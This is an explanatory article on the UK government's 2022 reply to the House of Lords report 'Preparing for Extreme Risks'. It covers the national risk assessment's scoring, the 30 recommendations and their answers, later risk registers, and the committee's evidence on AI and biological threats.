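# The UK government's 2022 response to the Lords report "Preparing for Extreme Risks"

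## The Lords inquiry, the risk system it examined and the reply in outline

On 17 March 2022 the UK government published its response to a House of Lords committee that had spent more than a year examining how the country assesses and plans for disasters. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), "the reply" from here on, answers the committee's 30 recommendations one at a time. It is a Command Paper (CP 641), a document that a minister formally presents to Parliament, and it has no legal force. Committees of the Lords, the unelected upper house, can take evidence and make recommendations. By convention the government responds in writing, but it doesn't have to do what a committee asks. The reply sets out what ministers were willing to promise at the time, and the Cabinet Office lists it on its website as a policy paper.

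Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom chaired the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 3 December 2021. The committee ceased to exist on publication, according to the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee* page, so it could not question ministers about the government's reply. The full House debated the report on 12 January 2023, almost ten months after the reply.

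### Why the Lords held an inquiry

Covid-19 prompted the inquiry. In the 2017 edition of the National Risk Register (NRR), the government's public list of major risks, officials had expected a new infectious disease to cause up to 100 deaths in the UK. By the time the committee reported, Covid-19 had killed more than 140,000 people. Lord Arbuthnot contrasted the two figures in the press notice, UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. When he opened the debate in the House of Lords (2023), he put the toll at about 211,000.

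Planners had ranked a pandemic among the highest-priority security risks for a decade, but they had influenza in mind. The estimate of 100 deaths was for a new disease. They had therefore imagined the wrong variant of a risk already at the top of their list, which is arguably more worrying than omitting the risk, because a longer list would not have fixed the problem.

Lord Rees of Ludlow, the Astronomer Royal, suggested to the Lords authorities a special committee on how the country assesses and plans for risks of every kind. The House appointed one on 15 October 2020 to consider "risk assessment and risk planning in the context of disruptive national hazards". Members stressed that they were not running a Covid inquiry. They received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions between November 2020 and June 2021. They began with central government, then took case studies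 including artificial intelligence, biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear, oil and gas industries. Later sessions covered insurers, the armed forces, the voluntary sector, local emergency planners and the devolved administrations.

The government also let the committee read part of its classified risk assessment, at the lower of two levels of secrecy. Members used it to check their conclusions but did not discuss its contents in the report. Outside readers can check the committee's criticisms against the public evidence and the published register, but not against the classified material.

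There is no agreed definition of an extreme risk, so the House of Lords committee wrote its own. It defined extreme risks as high-impact events that would cause "widespread damage to many aspects of our society" and compromise the government's strategic objectives. They can occur globally, nationally or regionally, and could bring significant loss of life, loss of value or substantial harm to society. The definition sets no probability threshold, so whether a risk is extreme depends only on its impact. The word "events" does not quite fit the committee's view that slow-building dangers, such as antimicrobial resistance and melting permafrost, are also extreme risks.

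### The risk system as it stood in 2021

The system centred on the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the most serious threats and hazards facing the UK and its interests overseas. In official usage, threats differ from hazards in that they involve malicious intent. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit for emergency planning, oversaw a new edition every two years. The 2019 edition covered about 130 risks.

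Government departments identified risks for the NSRA, each in its own field. For each risk, the department wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, consulting outside experts, its own chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry. Such a scenario is a judgement, set somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one, and officials intended it for planning, not as a forecast. The secretariat then sent the scenario to independent expert groups, who reviewed and challenged it, and returned it to the department for scoring.

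Departments scored each scenario from one to five for likelihood and for impact. The likelihood score measured the chance of the risk occurring in the next two years, based on historical data and numerical models where available and expert judgement otherwise. The impact score covered harm to human welfare, the economy, essential services, the environment, public behaviour, security and international relations. Each extra point on either scale meant a tenfold increase, so a five represented 10,000 times as much as a one. Taken at face value, a risk with a likelihood of two and an impact of five carried the same expected harm as one with a likelihood of five and an impact of two, though the two would need very different preparations. Counting deaths alone, the Covid error (100 against 140,000) was equivalent to a little over three points on the impact scale.

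Departmental chief scientific advisers checked the completed assessments. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser and committees of officials and ministers then reviewed and signed off the full set. The government then published the NRR, the public version of the NSRA. The NRR described the main risks, what the government was doing about them and how households and businesses could prepare. The edition current during the inquiry was dated 18 December 2020.

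Government used the finished assessment to plan at two levels. Nationally, each risk had a lead government department, whose Secretary of State was responsible for plans to prevent, reduce or respond to it. The secretariat helped departments and played what the report called a "refereeing role", but it had no power to interrogate their plans or formally audit them. Secretaries of State answered for the plans to the Cabinet Office and, according to the committee, "arguably, the Prime Minister".

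Local resilience forums, which are partnerships of the emergency services, councils, NHS bodies and agencies such as the Environment Agency, received the less secret version of the NSRA in hard copy and drew up risk assessments and plans for their own areas. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 places legal duties on the forums' members rather than on the forums themselves. "Category 1" responders, such as the police, councils and hospitals, must assess risks, write emergency plans, warn and inform the public and share information with each other. "Category 2" responders, such as transport and utility companies, need only cooperate and share information. The Act also allows ministers to make temporary emergency regulations, but in the pandemic the government relied on the Public Health Act 1984 and a new Coronavirus Act instead.

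### What the committee found

The system had a high reputation before the pandemic, and the secretariat's director, Roger Hargreaves, told the committee that other governments regarded the NSRA as a gold standard. The committee concluded that the NSRA was not rigorous enough to justify this confidence. It found the process centralised and opaque, with what the report called an "unacceptable and unnecessary level of secrecy", and the people who would have to respond to a disaster struggled to get the information they needed. The assessment handled risks one by one, so it missed disasters that cascade from one system into another. It also dealt poorly with slow-building risks and was biased against unlikely but very damaging ones (a separate section covers these flaws in timescale and scoring). The assessment was too loosely connected to practical preparation, nobody independent checked the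 plans, and spending rules discouraged departments from paying for prevention. The committee proposed building general resilience, meaning capacities that would help in many kinds of emergency, including ones nobody had predicted, and wanted businesses, volunteers and the public to be involved.

### The 30 answers

The government said in its reply that it agreed with the "spirit" of the report and had already identified many of the improvements through its own reviews. Nearly every numbered answer opens with a verdict. The answers are grouped below by how they open.

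| Opening verdict | Number | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9 | A ministerial subcommittee on risk (1); skills and training (4); international work (5); funding for local resilience forums (8); communication with the devolved administrations (10); guidance on voluntary groups (13); a course for rising leaders (16); a new Biological Security Strategy (18); up-to-date online guidance (29) |
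| Agreed "in principle" | 18 | An independent resilience office (2); a spending target (3); duties of local forums and sharing information with them (6, 7, 9, 28); insurance (11); a public brochure (15); crisis plans for major risks (17); reform of the NSRA (19); a business forum (20); voluntary groups' part in risk assessment (21, 23); an online NRR (22); standards, audit and scrutiny by Parliament (24, 25); exercises (27); reservoir plans (30) |
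| Not accepted | 2 | Published continuity plans for infrastructure (12); pay for volunteers (14, in part) |
| Held over | 1 | A new name for the Civil Contingencies Secretariat (26) |

The middle category is the hardest to interpret. In recommendation 20, the committee asked for a standing forum of trade associations and professional bodies to meet around each new NSRA. The government agreed with the principle and committed to delivering it through a business sub-group of the UK Resilience Forum, a consultative body it had founded in 2021, which is close to full acceptance. Recommendation 15 asked for a brochure on preparedness every two years, modelled on one that Sweden had sent to its households. The government again agreed with the principle, but it described that principle as "improving public awareness of risk", and ministers promised only to consider their methods. In November 2026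 a new Lords committee was still asking for a preparedness booklet for every household, as UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) shows.

An answer "in principle" could include full acceptance of part of a recommendation. Recommendation 25 combined several proposals for scrutiny, and the government accepted one of them outright, a yearly debate in Parliament on the NSRA.

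Accepting a recommendation did not always mean that the government had changed its position. In response to recommendation 8, on funding for local resilience forums, the Cabinet Office pointed to £7.5 million a year for three years that another department had already announced. The committee had wanted ringfenced funding sufficient for all the forums' responsibilities, and the government did not try to show that this sum was enough. Recommendation 16 asked ministers only to consider a residential course on national security and resilience, which they agreed to do.

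Both sides nevertheless treated the reply as a success for the committee. Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that the government had accepted the vast majority of the report in principle, and that the two refusals "were not central themes". Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister who answered him, went further. She said that nearly all the recommendations "were accepted in whole or in part", according to the record of her speeches in the debate, the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). This is true only if agreement in principle counts as partial acceptance. Otherwise, the government accepted nine of the 30 recommendations. The group of 18 includes several of the committee's largest proposals, such as the independent resilience office and the spending target.

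### The two refusals

Recommendation 12 concerned critical national infrastructure, meaning the power, water, transport, communications and other systems that daily life depends on. The committee wanted the law to require every regulated operator, public or private, to produce and publish an audited business continuity plan, which sets out how to keep the service going through a disruption. It also encouraged the energy regulator, Ofgem, and the business department to make operators of essential services report near misses, with a summary published each year.

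The government gave two main reasons for declining. It said that a further duty was unnecessary "at this point" because lead departments already worked closely with operators and encouraged them to write such plans, and that publishing sensitive plans could help an attacker. The first reason relies on the voluntary arrangement that the committee wanted to replace. The second is serious but applies only to publication, not to a duty to write a plan, have it audited and lodge it in confidence with a regulator. On near misses, the government answered that departments already encouraged operators to report "significant incidents". This is different from reporting near misses, which are valuable as evidence of incidents that almost happened. Ministers promised to keep the issue under review and said that officials were looking at whether infrastructure needed new cross-sector legislation.

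The government refused only part of recommendation 14, the call for it to be prepared to pay volunteers for days of work they missed while helping in a coordinated response. It gave no reason specific to pay, such as cost or the effect on people who volunteer for nothing. Instead, it described existing schemes, including an NHS reserve and its funding for a partnership of voluntary groups that had coordinated volunteers during Covid-19. The committee also thought the government's plan for a civilian emergency reserve lacked ambition. It wanted the government to build on existing voluntary organisations instead, map what they could do, set up one national point of coordination and consider teaching emergency skills after the age of 16. The government kept to its plan for a reserve drawn from current and former civil servants and separate from the voluntary sector, which was nearly the opposite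 of what the committee wanted.

Neville-Rolfe did not revisit either refusal in the 2023 debate, but by then the government had shifted somewhat on infrastructure. In the Resilience Framework of December 2022, the strategy that followed the reply, it promised to create common resilience standards for critical infrastructure and to do more to check operators' preparedness. For the highest-priority sectors without regulation, it would "consider enforcing standards through regulation", according to an extract released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). This was still some way short of a duty on every operator, but the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises the government, welcomed the plan for standards in *Commission welcomes resilience framework*.

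Progress since then has been slow. In 2026, four years after the Framework, a Treasury infrastructure official told a parliamentary committee that the Cabinet Office was still mapping the resilience standards in all 13 critical sectors and would finish by the end of the year. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, includes a pilot index of cyber resilience for infrastructure but no duty to write or publish continuity plans.

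The new Lords National Resilience Committee returned to the subject on 16 November 2026. In the House of Lords' *Are we ready?* it called for a statutory duty on companies, public bodies and services to run routine stress tests, which show how an organisation would cope with severe disruption. This revives the idea of legal compulsion but avoids the government's security objection, since an operator can run a test without publishing its plans. The narrower Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already before Parliament. Martin (2026) reported in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the committee judged the bill to fall short of the security standards the country needed.

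The idea of paying volunteers has not been revived in the same way. In July 2025 the government consulted on requiring Category 1 responders to establish and maintain partnerships with voluntary, community and faith groups. In December it postponed a decision, promising to do more analysis and look at options that do not need legislation. It has also set aside up to £2.5 million to support civil society organisations in England between October 2026 and March 2029, but this money goes to organisations, not to individuals who lose wages. The National Resilience Committee recommended registers of local volunteers, according to the London Emergencies Trust's *Lords report warns the UK is underprepared* (2026), and its summary calls for more civilian volunteers and reservists without addressing who should cover their lost earnings.

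## Changes to the national risk assessment and the public risk register

Recommendation 19, the committee's main technical advice, proposed nine changes to the NSRA. Recommendations 15 and 22 dealt with how the government informs the public about risk. Ministers agreed with all three "in principle". Over the next four years they carried out a fair amount of the advice, including much of one proposal that they had avoided addressing in their reply.

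### How the scores behave

According to the committee, each point on the NSRA's five-point scales for likelihood and impact represented a tenfold increase. This let officials put floods, terrorist attacks and financial crises on a single chart, but it also meant that a tenfold error moved a risk by only one point.

The House of Lords committee warned that estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by at least a factor of ten, particularly for malicious acts, where statistics are scarce. On a chart where each point represents a tenfold increase, an error of that size shifts a risk by only one square. For example, a hypothetical rare catastrophe might score one for likelihood and five for impact, while a middling risk scores three on both. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by impact, which on this scale amounts to adding the scores, so both risks total six and appear equally serious. If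 officials have put the likelihood of the catastrophe ten times too low, its correct total is seven and its expected harm is ten times that of the middling risk.

Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that officials averaged the impact scores across different types of harm, and that the result was not meaningful. The scores stand for powers of ten. If a risk scores five on one of the seven dimensions of impact, such as essential services, and one on the other six, the average of the underlying harms is (100,000 + 6 × 10) ÷ 7, or about 14,300, which corresponds to a score of about 4.2. The average of the scores is only 11 ÷ 7, or about 1.6, which makes the risk look minor and understates the average harm nearly 400-fold.

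The real scales were less regular than the committee described. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review of the NSRA's method, reproduces the chart from the 2020 NRR. The chart's likelihood bands run from below 1 in 500 to above 125 in 500, in fivefold steps, and refer to the next year. The two-year period was used to decide whether to include a risk. The impact bands rise tenfold for economic cost but only about fivefold for deaths. On these bands, the rare catastrophe in the first illustration would be about 25 times less likely than the middling risk and 100 times more costly, so it would already rank higher. The illustrations show how the errors arise, but not their exact size in practice.

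The published bands also have a ceiling, which matters more for extreme risks. The top level starts at 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, so an accident that killed 1,500 people would reach the same level for deaths as an influenza pandemic that killed 750,000, the upper end of the government's 2017 estimate. The Covid-19 error would span about three levels on a scale where each level was ten times the last, but it spans only two on the published scale.

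### The committee's objections

Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the two-year window. He argued that officials can give a more nuanced account of a risk over a short period, and are less sure which way it will develop over a longer one. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee agreed with Vallance, concluding that the short window led planners to underrate rare and slow-building risks and left them with outdated assessments of fast-changing ones. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, called a risk's speed of change its "velocity" and wanted officials to assess it separately.

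A two-year forecast is little use for a reservoir or a vaccine factory that takes ten years to plan and build, although Hargreaves was right that shorter forecasts are usually firmer. A longer window mainly helps with risks that are growing, and with rare ones that would otherwise miss the threshold for inclusion. If a severe solar storm is equally likely every year, extending the window raises its score, but it also raises the scores of most other natural hazards by a similar amount, so their order hardly changes.

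The committee also doubted that anyone could quantify the likelihood of many risks, and thought the chart might create "a false sense of confidence". Vallance cautioned decision-makers against using a risk's position on the chart to decide how much attention it deserved. The 2010 eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull showed the danger of relying on recent national experience. Its ash closed 300 airports in 12 European countries and cost airlines $1.7 billion. Icelandic eruptions are frequent, but neither the 2008 nor the 2010 register mentioned volcanoes.

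Another objection was that the NSRA assessed each risk separately. Jim Hall, an infrastructure researcher at Oxford, described simulations in which 40% of electricity failures caused other infrastructure to fail. In separate work, he and his colleagues found that 15% of homes were at risk of flooding, but 60% depended on infrastructure that was itself at risk. A list of separate hazards would miss most of that second group. Ian Lisk, another witness, warned that no country had worked out how to represent such links.

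Secrecy made all of this harder to correct. The Academy, which consulted more than 130 people and organisations involved with the NSRA, found that security restrictions could separate the people analysing a threat from those who would respond to it. The committee wanted more openness but also a shorter document, since the NSRA grew with every edition, and these aims proved difficult to combine.

### Nine proposals and their answers

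Recommendation 19 would have replaced the NSRA with a "National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment", tied to emergency plans and preventive measures. The table lists the recommendation's nine parts alongside the Cabinet Office's answers.

| The committee's proposal | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| Organise the assessment around consequences that many emergencies share, with a short list of the gravest risks | Existing planning assumptions already took this approach |
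| Group risks by Ortwin Renn's classes | "Due consideration" after the next NSRA |
| Plot impact against vulnerability, as well as against likelihood | Would consider a stronger focus on vulnerability, and show more clearly how assessments allowed for it |
| Present several scenarios where a risk could take different forms | Agreed, where this would reduce uncertainty and the impacts and response would differ |
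| Include cascading scenarios, using models of linked infrastructure | Would run exercises on cascading and simultaneous risks after the next NSRA |
| Look five years ahead, reassess every year or faster, and add 15-year assessments for some risks | Up to five years where possible, continuous updating and a separate method for chronic risks; no answer on 15 years |
| Presume publication unless there is a direct national security risk | Agreed to share "as much of the NSRA as possible"; no presumption |
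| Identify the data needed for a response when assessing each risk | The National Situation Centre was already collecting data on NSRA risks |
| Put the NSRA and NRR on an interactive web portal | The centre's data provided a basis for this, and the government would look to do the same for the next NRR |

The government and the committee agreed most clearly on scenarios and updating. Several of the government's other answers describe existing work. The planning assumptions, for example, combine the shared effects of all NSRA risks, such as mass casualties or lost power, so that officials can build capabilities for use in many emergencies. The committee had already described these assumptions as one means of planning by outcome, but it wanted the whole document arranged by outcome.

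Renn, a German risk researcher, sorts risks by how governments need to manage them. He uses nine indicators, including the extent and probability of damage, uncertainty, reversibility, delay and the potential for social unrest, and distils them into six classes named after figures from Greek myth:

- **Damocles' sword:** severe but improbable, such as an accident at a nuclear plant.
- **Cyclops:** severe, with a very uncertain likelihood, such as an earthquake.
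- **Pythia:** likelihood and damage both highly uncertain, such as human interference in an ecosystem.
- **Pandora's box:** also uncertain, but with lasting, widespread and irreversible damage, such as pollution from persistent chemicals.
- **Cassandra:** likely, severe and fairly well understood, but so delayed that people worry too little, such as climate change.
- **Medusa:** improbable and minor, but much more alarming to the public than to experts, such as radiation from mobile phones.

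Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of this classification system. It would put two risks from the same industry in different classes if they called for different responses, whereas the NSRA grouped risks by subject. The committee accepted that the names of the classes might need to change. The government promised only to consider the classes, and the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) still has subject headings such as "State threats" and "Accidents and systems failures".

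The National Situation Centre, a government unit that brings together data and analysts for use in a crisis, opened in September 2021, before the committee reported. It addressed a failure that Vallance had described to the committee, the "enormous difficulty" in getting data at the start of the pandemic. By the time the government replied, the centre had organised its data around the NSRA and could show how risks were connected, but it was struggling to recruit digital specialists because private firms paid more. The government did not promise that each new risk assessment would list the data responders would need.

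The government neither accepted nor refused the committee's request for 15-year assessments of chronic risks, low-likelihood risks, risks with unpredictable timing and the most significant risks, and it gave no reason. It did explain why it kept the assessment period short for malicious risks, saying that uncertainty became "unacceptably high" beyond two years. It also omitted the committee's presumption of publication, which would have made officials justify keeping something secret. Ministers said instead that information should go to everyone who "needs" it, in a suitable format, which leaves readers to justify seeing it.

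### The Academy's review and the new method

Much of the new method came from a parallel review of the 2019 NSRA by the Royal Academy of Engineering. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the review in January 2021, almost a year before the committee reported. Several of the Academy's 13 recommendations matched the committee's, including a range of scenarios for each risk, a map of the links between risks and a review of security classifications. The two sets of recommendations were not entirely independent, because Hall and another of the committee's witnesses, Kristen MacAskill, were members of the group that guided the Academy's work.

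The two reviews disagreed about chronic risks, and the government followed the Academy. The committee wanted to keep chronic risks in the NSRA and look further ahead. The Academy recommended a separate but linked process, because a reasonable worst-case scenario describes an event, and a chronic risk such as antimicrobial resistance doesn't happen on a single day. Local planners also found chronic risks confusing. The Academy warned that if an assessment looks too far ahead, it can become unclear who should act on it. This is probably the best argument against the 15-year proposal, though the government did not use it.

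Separating chronic risks from the main register risked leaving them without any assessment, and for some time they had none. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks, appeared on 8 July 2025, more than three years after the reply. It covers 26 risks in seven themes, from security and technology to the environment and the economy. Officials have since strengthened the link to the main register. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* described policymakers as "encouraged" to consider chronic risks at each update. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), departments must now provide evidence of how chronic risks interact with acute ones and make them worse.

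This partly meets the case for assessing risks over a longer period. It does not change the timescale for rare, sudden events such as a large eruption or solar storm, which remain in the acute register and are assessed over five years. Malicious risks are still assessed over two years.

The new time windows could easily mislead readers who compare editions, or who compare attacks with accidents in the 2026 edition. The 2026 chart has the same percentage bands as the 2020 one, but the 2020 bands referred to a single year. For example, a natural hazard with a 0.4% chance of occurring each year has about a 2% chance over five years, so its likelihood score rises from two to three although the danger is unchanged. A malicious threat with the same yearly chance has a 0.8% chance over two years and still scores two.

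Impact scoring seems to have improved. The government now describes the overall score as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. It does not give a formula, but under such a rule the risk in the second illustration would score close to five instead of 1.6.

The government has made less progress on vulnerability. The committee's evidence was largely about weak points in systems, such as a substation on which a whole region depends. Since then, officials have set up an expert panel on how emergencies create or worsen inequalities, issued guidance on people at particular risk and built maps showing where residents may need extra help. This work is useful, but it addresses the vulnerability of people rather than systems. The Academy's most radical proposal was to pilot a chart of impact against preparedness using one risk, which would have shown where the country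 was least ready. The published register has no such chart and still plots only impact against likelihood.

The Royal Academy of Engineering reported that the government had implemented many of its recommendations for the 2021–22 assessment, but it cited the government's reply as its source. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) also credits the review with changes to the 2023 assessment and register. The university employs Joan Cordiner, who chaired the review. Later, in the Academy's *Academy comments on government response to COVID inquiry module*, its trustee Paul Taylor welcomed the government's progress.

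### The registers since 2020

The 2020 register covered 38 risks in a PDF of about 140 pages. The next edition appeared in 2023, although the normal interval was two years. The Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* reported that it contained 89 risks. The new edition drew on a classified assessment that officials had completed in 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023).

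The number of risks in the public register more than doubled between the 2020 and 2023 editions. Much of the increase came from dividing broad categories into specific scenarios. The 2020 edition had one entry for major transport accidents, while the 2023 edition has separate entries for rail accidents, large passenger ships and aviation collisions. Separate entries are more useful to local planners, because a sinking ferry and a derailed train need different rescuers. They also make the register longer, and the committee had already complained about its length.

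The biggest change was greater openness. The Cabinet Office (2023) described its new approach as "transparent by default" and said it had declassified more information than ever. For the first time since 2008, the public register had the same structure and method as the classified assessment. Officials withheld information in a small number of cases, for national security or commercial reasons. This is close to the presumption of publication that the government's 2022 response had not granted, although the commercial exception goes beyond what the committee proposed. In the UK Government's *Foreword*, the minister argued that government could not tackle the risks alone and therefore had to be more open about them.

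Continuous updating took longer to reach the public register. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025*, published on 16 January 2025, was the first edition to draw on the "live" process promised in the reply, in which departments reassess risks more often rather than on a fixed cycle. The *National Risk Register 2026* followed 18 months later, on 14 July 2026. Officials now update the register "at appropriate intervals". This suits fast-moving risks, but Gideon Henderson, the environment department's chief scientific adviser, had warned the committee that without a regular deadline nobody is forced to act.

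The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and eight "linked scenarios". Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks, including interference in the democratic process and cyber attacks on water infrastructure and police systems. The linked scenarios appear to deliver some of the promised variety within a single risk, though most entries still have one reasonable worst case. The edition also shows cascading effects more clearly. In the guide, officials describe how a national power failure would rapidly disrupt water, fuel and communications, drawing on lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. They also raised the impact rating for a drinking-water supply failure to the top level after finding much greater effects on essential services than they had expected.

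### Advice for the public

In recommendation 22, the committee called for an online NRR that would be updated as risks changed, give individuals practical advice and be supported by a continuing media campaign. The government replied that it was exploring ways to host a live, accessible version and developing a communications plan, but it did not commit to a campaign. Readers can now browse the risk assessments in the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* online or download a PDF.

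The government aims the register at emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations, rather than at households as the committee had envisaged, and directs everyone else to a separate website called Prepare. There is a good case for dividing the two. Brooke Rogers, a professor who gave evidence to the committee, doubted that one document could serve both professionals and the public without a major redesign. The short guide to the 2026 edition is also mainly for professionals, though it lists example priorities for each of England's 38 local resilience forums and mentions simple household steps, such as testing alarms and joining utility companies' registers of customers who may need extra help.

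Recommendation 15 called for a brochure, based on Sweden's, covering general principles of resilience, ways to prepare, what to do in an emergency and where to find more information. The committee had found little evidence that such information causes panic. The government chose to publish its advice online instead. This is a weaker answer because people have to look for a website, while a brochure also reaches those who have never thought about the subject. Penny Mordaunt, the minister responsible for resilience during the inquiry, had made much the same point about the register: "Nobody here is expecting people to go and rummage through GOV.UK".

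The missing campaign may now happen. In its July 2026 progress report, the Cabinet Office promised to run a national public engagement campaign, built around the Prepare website, later in the year. It can use its public surveys to check whether the message gets through. The second, *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026), has tables that compare its results with those from 2025.

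## Artificial intelligence, biological threats and other catastrophic risks

The committee's fourth evidence session, on 13 January 2021, was about the risks of technology. The four witnesses were Stephen Cave, who ran the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge; Simon Beard, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Caroline Gorski, who led a data science business within Rolls-Royce; and John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*. Their evidence, in the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021), raised the question of where AI belongs in a list of national risks, which officials are still working on.

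### Steam engines and separate events

Cave thought AI should not have its own entry in the government's risk assessment, because it would change the odds of many different disasters and a single entry would miss most of its effect. The assessment covered two digital dangers, cyber attacks and disinformation, presumably because both were distinct enough to have their own entries. AI, he argued, is a general technology, more like steam or electricity. A committee studying the steam engine 200 years ago might have worried about exploding engines and hands caught in the gears, and missed the industrialisation of warfare, rapid urbanisation and the rise of a new working class.

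Cave proposed starting from a few outcomes the country wants to avoid, such as civil unrest, the collapse of critical infrastructure or the failure of the democratic process. Analysts would then ask what makes each one more likely. For civil unrest, the factors might include online disinformation and mass unemployment caused by automation, which could be worse in combination. Cave was speaking a week after the storming of the US Capitol, and asked the committee to imagine the same political situation with a few million lorry drivers out of work. The existing assessment mixed causes, such as cyber attacks, with outcomes, such as unrest, and assigned each to a single department. Under his scheme, every department would contribute what it knew about each outcome, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate them without needing new powers.

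The scheme would make it harder to tell who is responsible, and Cave himself called clear departmental accountability crucial. His analogy is also limited, because steam boilers exploded and somebody had to make them safer. A technology that transforms society can also cause accidents of its own, and those accidents need their own plans.

Beard criticised the whole NSRA. He thought its origins in national security had shaped what officials noticed. They gave a lot of attention to attacks, a reasonable amount to accidents and very little to systemic risks, which arise from how the parts of a system depend on each other. They treated risks as outside events and looked only at the immediate future. Technological risks need action now, he said, but will take years to reach their full extent. His centre had found a similar weakness at the Ministry of Defence, which assessed the risks of new technologies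 under current conditions when it bought them, but didn't consider how they would interact with whatever else existed 10, 20 or 30 years later.

### The questions about AI

Most of the committee's questions about AI itself concerned industry, public understanding and cyber security. Gorski described a toolkit that Rolls-Royce had released a month earlier for checking AI in safety-critical work, such as robots that inspect engine components. She used "trustworthiness" to mean a developer's ability to show that an algorithm behaves as expected throughout its life. She distinguished this from fairness and safety, because an algorithm can be entirely predictable and still do "appalling things". She thought public discussion dealt mostly with fairness and was not yet mature enough for people to ask proper questions about safety.

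Cave reported a survey of about 1,000 people, carried out with the BBC. About 40% described AI fairly accurately, and about 25% described robots. He said people can be manipulated if they trust AI too much and may reject useful systems if they fear it too much. Lord Rees asked whether AI would feed an arms race between cyber attackers and defenders. Beard answered that the race had been going on for 30 or 40 years, and that AI was getting better at exploiting the weakest point, people, by deceiving them or finding out things they thought were private.

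Only Thornhill mentioned the dispute over whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. He placed the computer scientist Stuart Russell at one end and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other. No one discussed an AI system escaping human control. The session took place almost two years before ChatGPT's release, and the most advanced system anyone mentioned was GPT-3, an earlier text generator from OpenAI.

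The witnesses also saw limits to prediction. Beard told the House of Lords committee that trained forecasters can do well up to about 12 months ahead, but he knew of no real evidence that anyone does better than anyone else beyond that. He saw horizon scanning, the systematic search for emerging risks, mainly as a way to pool the knowledge of very different people. He wanted the government to publish how it was done so that experts who had been left out could object. Thornhill sat on a panel of technologists who tried to forecast which inventions would matter most, and their estimates became unreliable whenever they considered two technologies together. If that is typical, a single likelihood score is especially unsuitable for AI.

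### What reached the report and the reply

The House of Lords committee used little of this evidence in its conclusions. It recorded the four witnesses' support for international action on AI, and quoted written evidence from Beard's centre that national efforts on extreme risks should include seeking international agreements. In paragraph 202, the committee objected to the two-year window and mentioned technological risks in particular. None of its 30 recommendations was specific to AI.

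Recommendation 19 included an idea close to Cave's, that officials should organise the NSRA around consequences shared by many emergencies. But the committee wanted responders to be ready for a loss of power whatever its cause, whereas Cave wanted analysts to work out how technology was changing the chance of losing power. The government answered by pointing to its existing planning assumptions, which help responders prepare but don't help analysts work out how that chance is changing.

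The committee's most pointed finding on new technology, in paragraph 42, concerns the Office for Science and Technology Strategy. The Prime Minister had announced the office in June 2021, led by Sir Patrick Vallance, to help ministers pursue "scientific and technological advantage". Its "insights function" would supply information on emerging technology, horizon scanning and assessments of capability. Vallance told the committee that there were no plans for this work to inform the NSRA, the list of national risks.

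The government did not respond to this point. In its answer on an independent resilience office, the Cabinet Office mentioned the Technology and Science Insights function, which was then being set up within the Government Office for Science. It described what the function would produce in almost the same words as paragraph 42, but did not say whether any of it would be used in the NSRA. Ministers could have answered paragraph 42 in one sentence, but had no formal need to because it was an observation and not a recommendation.

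Neither "artificial intelligence" nor "AI" appears in the government's response. The nearest phrases are "emerging technology", "use of digital technology" and a reference to rapid scientific advances in the answer on biological security. Elsewhere, officials described a quarterly review of the civil emergencies expected over the next six months. Six months is a sensible period for storms or strikes, but far too short for the kind of change that Cave and Beard had in mind.

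The government promised a Foresight project, which came closer to their advice. The Government Office for Science would study how long-term trends, such as population ageing, climate change and the use of digital technology, could interact with risks already in the NSRA or create new ones. This approach treats technology as something that alters other risks, as Cave had proposed. Ministers did not give a date for the project or say what would follow from it. The government's chronic risks analysis of July 2025 covers similar topics, including the links between slow-moving trends and sudden emergencies.

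### The Biological Security Strategy

The House of Lords committee complained that the government already had a reasonable strategy for biological threats but had barely used it. The 2018 Biological Security Strategy covered major outbreaks, antimicrobial resistance, deliberate attacks, and animal and plant diseases. One of its 48 pages dealt with implementation. A board of senior officials was to oversee the work and report to a ministerial subcommittee on threats and hazards, but the government disbanded the subcommittee in July 2019, a year after publishing the strategy. Opi Outhwaite, a legal academic, told the committee that officials had implemented "very little" of the strategy by the time Covid-19 emerged.

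Beard cited the same strategy as an example of how the NSRA could distort policy. He said the people who drafted it had favoured defences that work against many diseases, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and better national laboratories. But the NSRA treated each disease separately and ranked pandemic influenza first, and policy followed the ranking. His explanation of why planning was so narrow is persuasive, although even a well-run programme would have had only about 18 months to build those defences before the pandemic.

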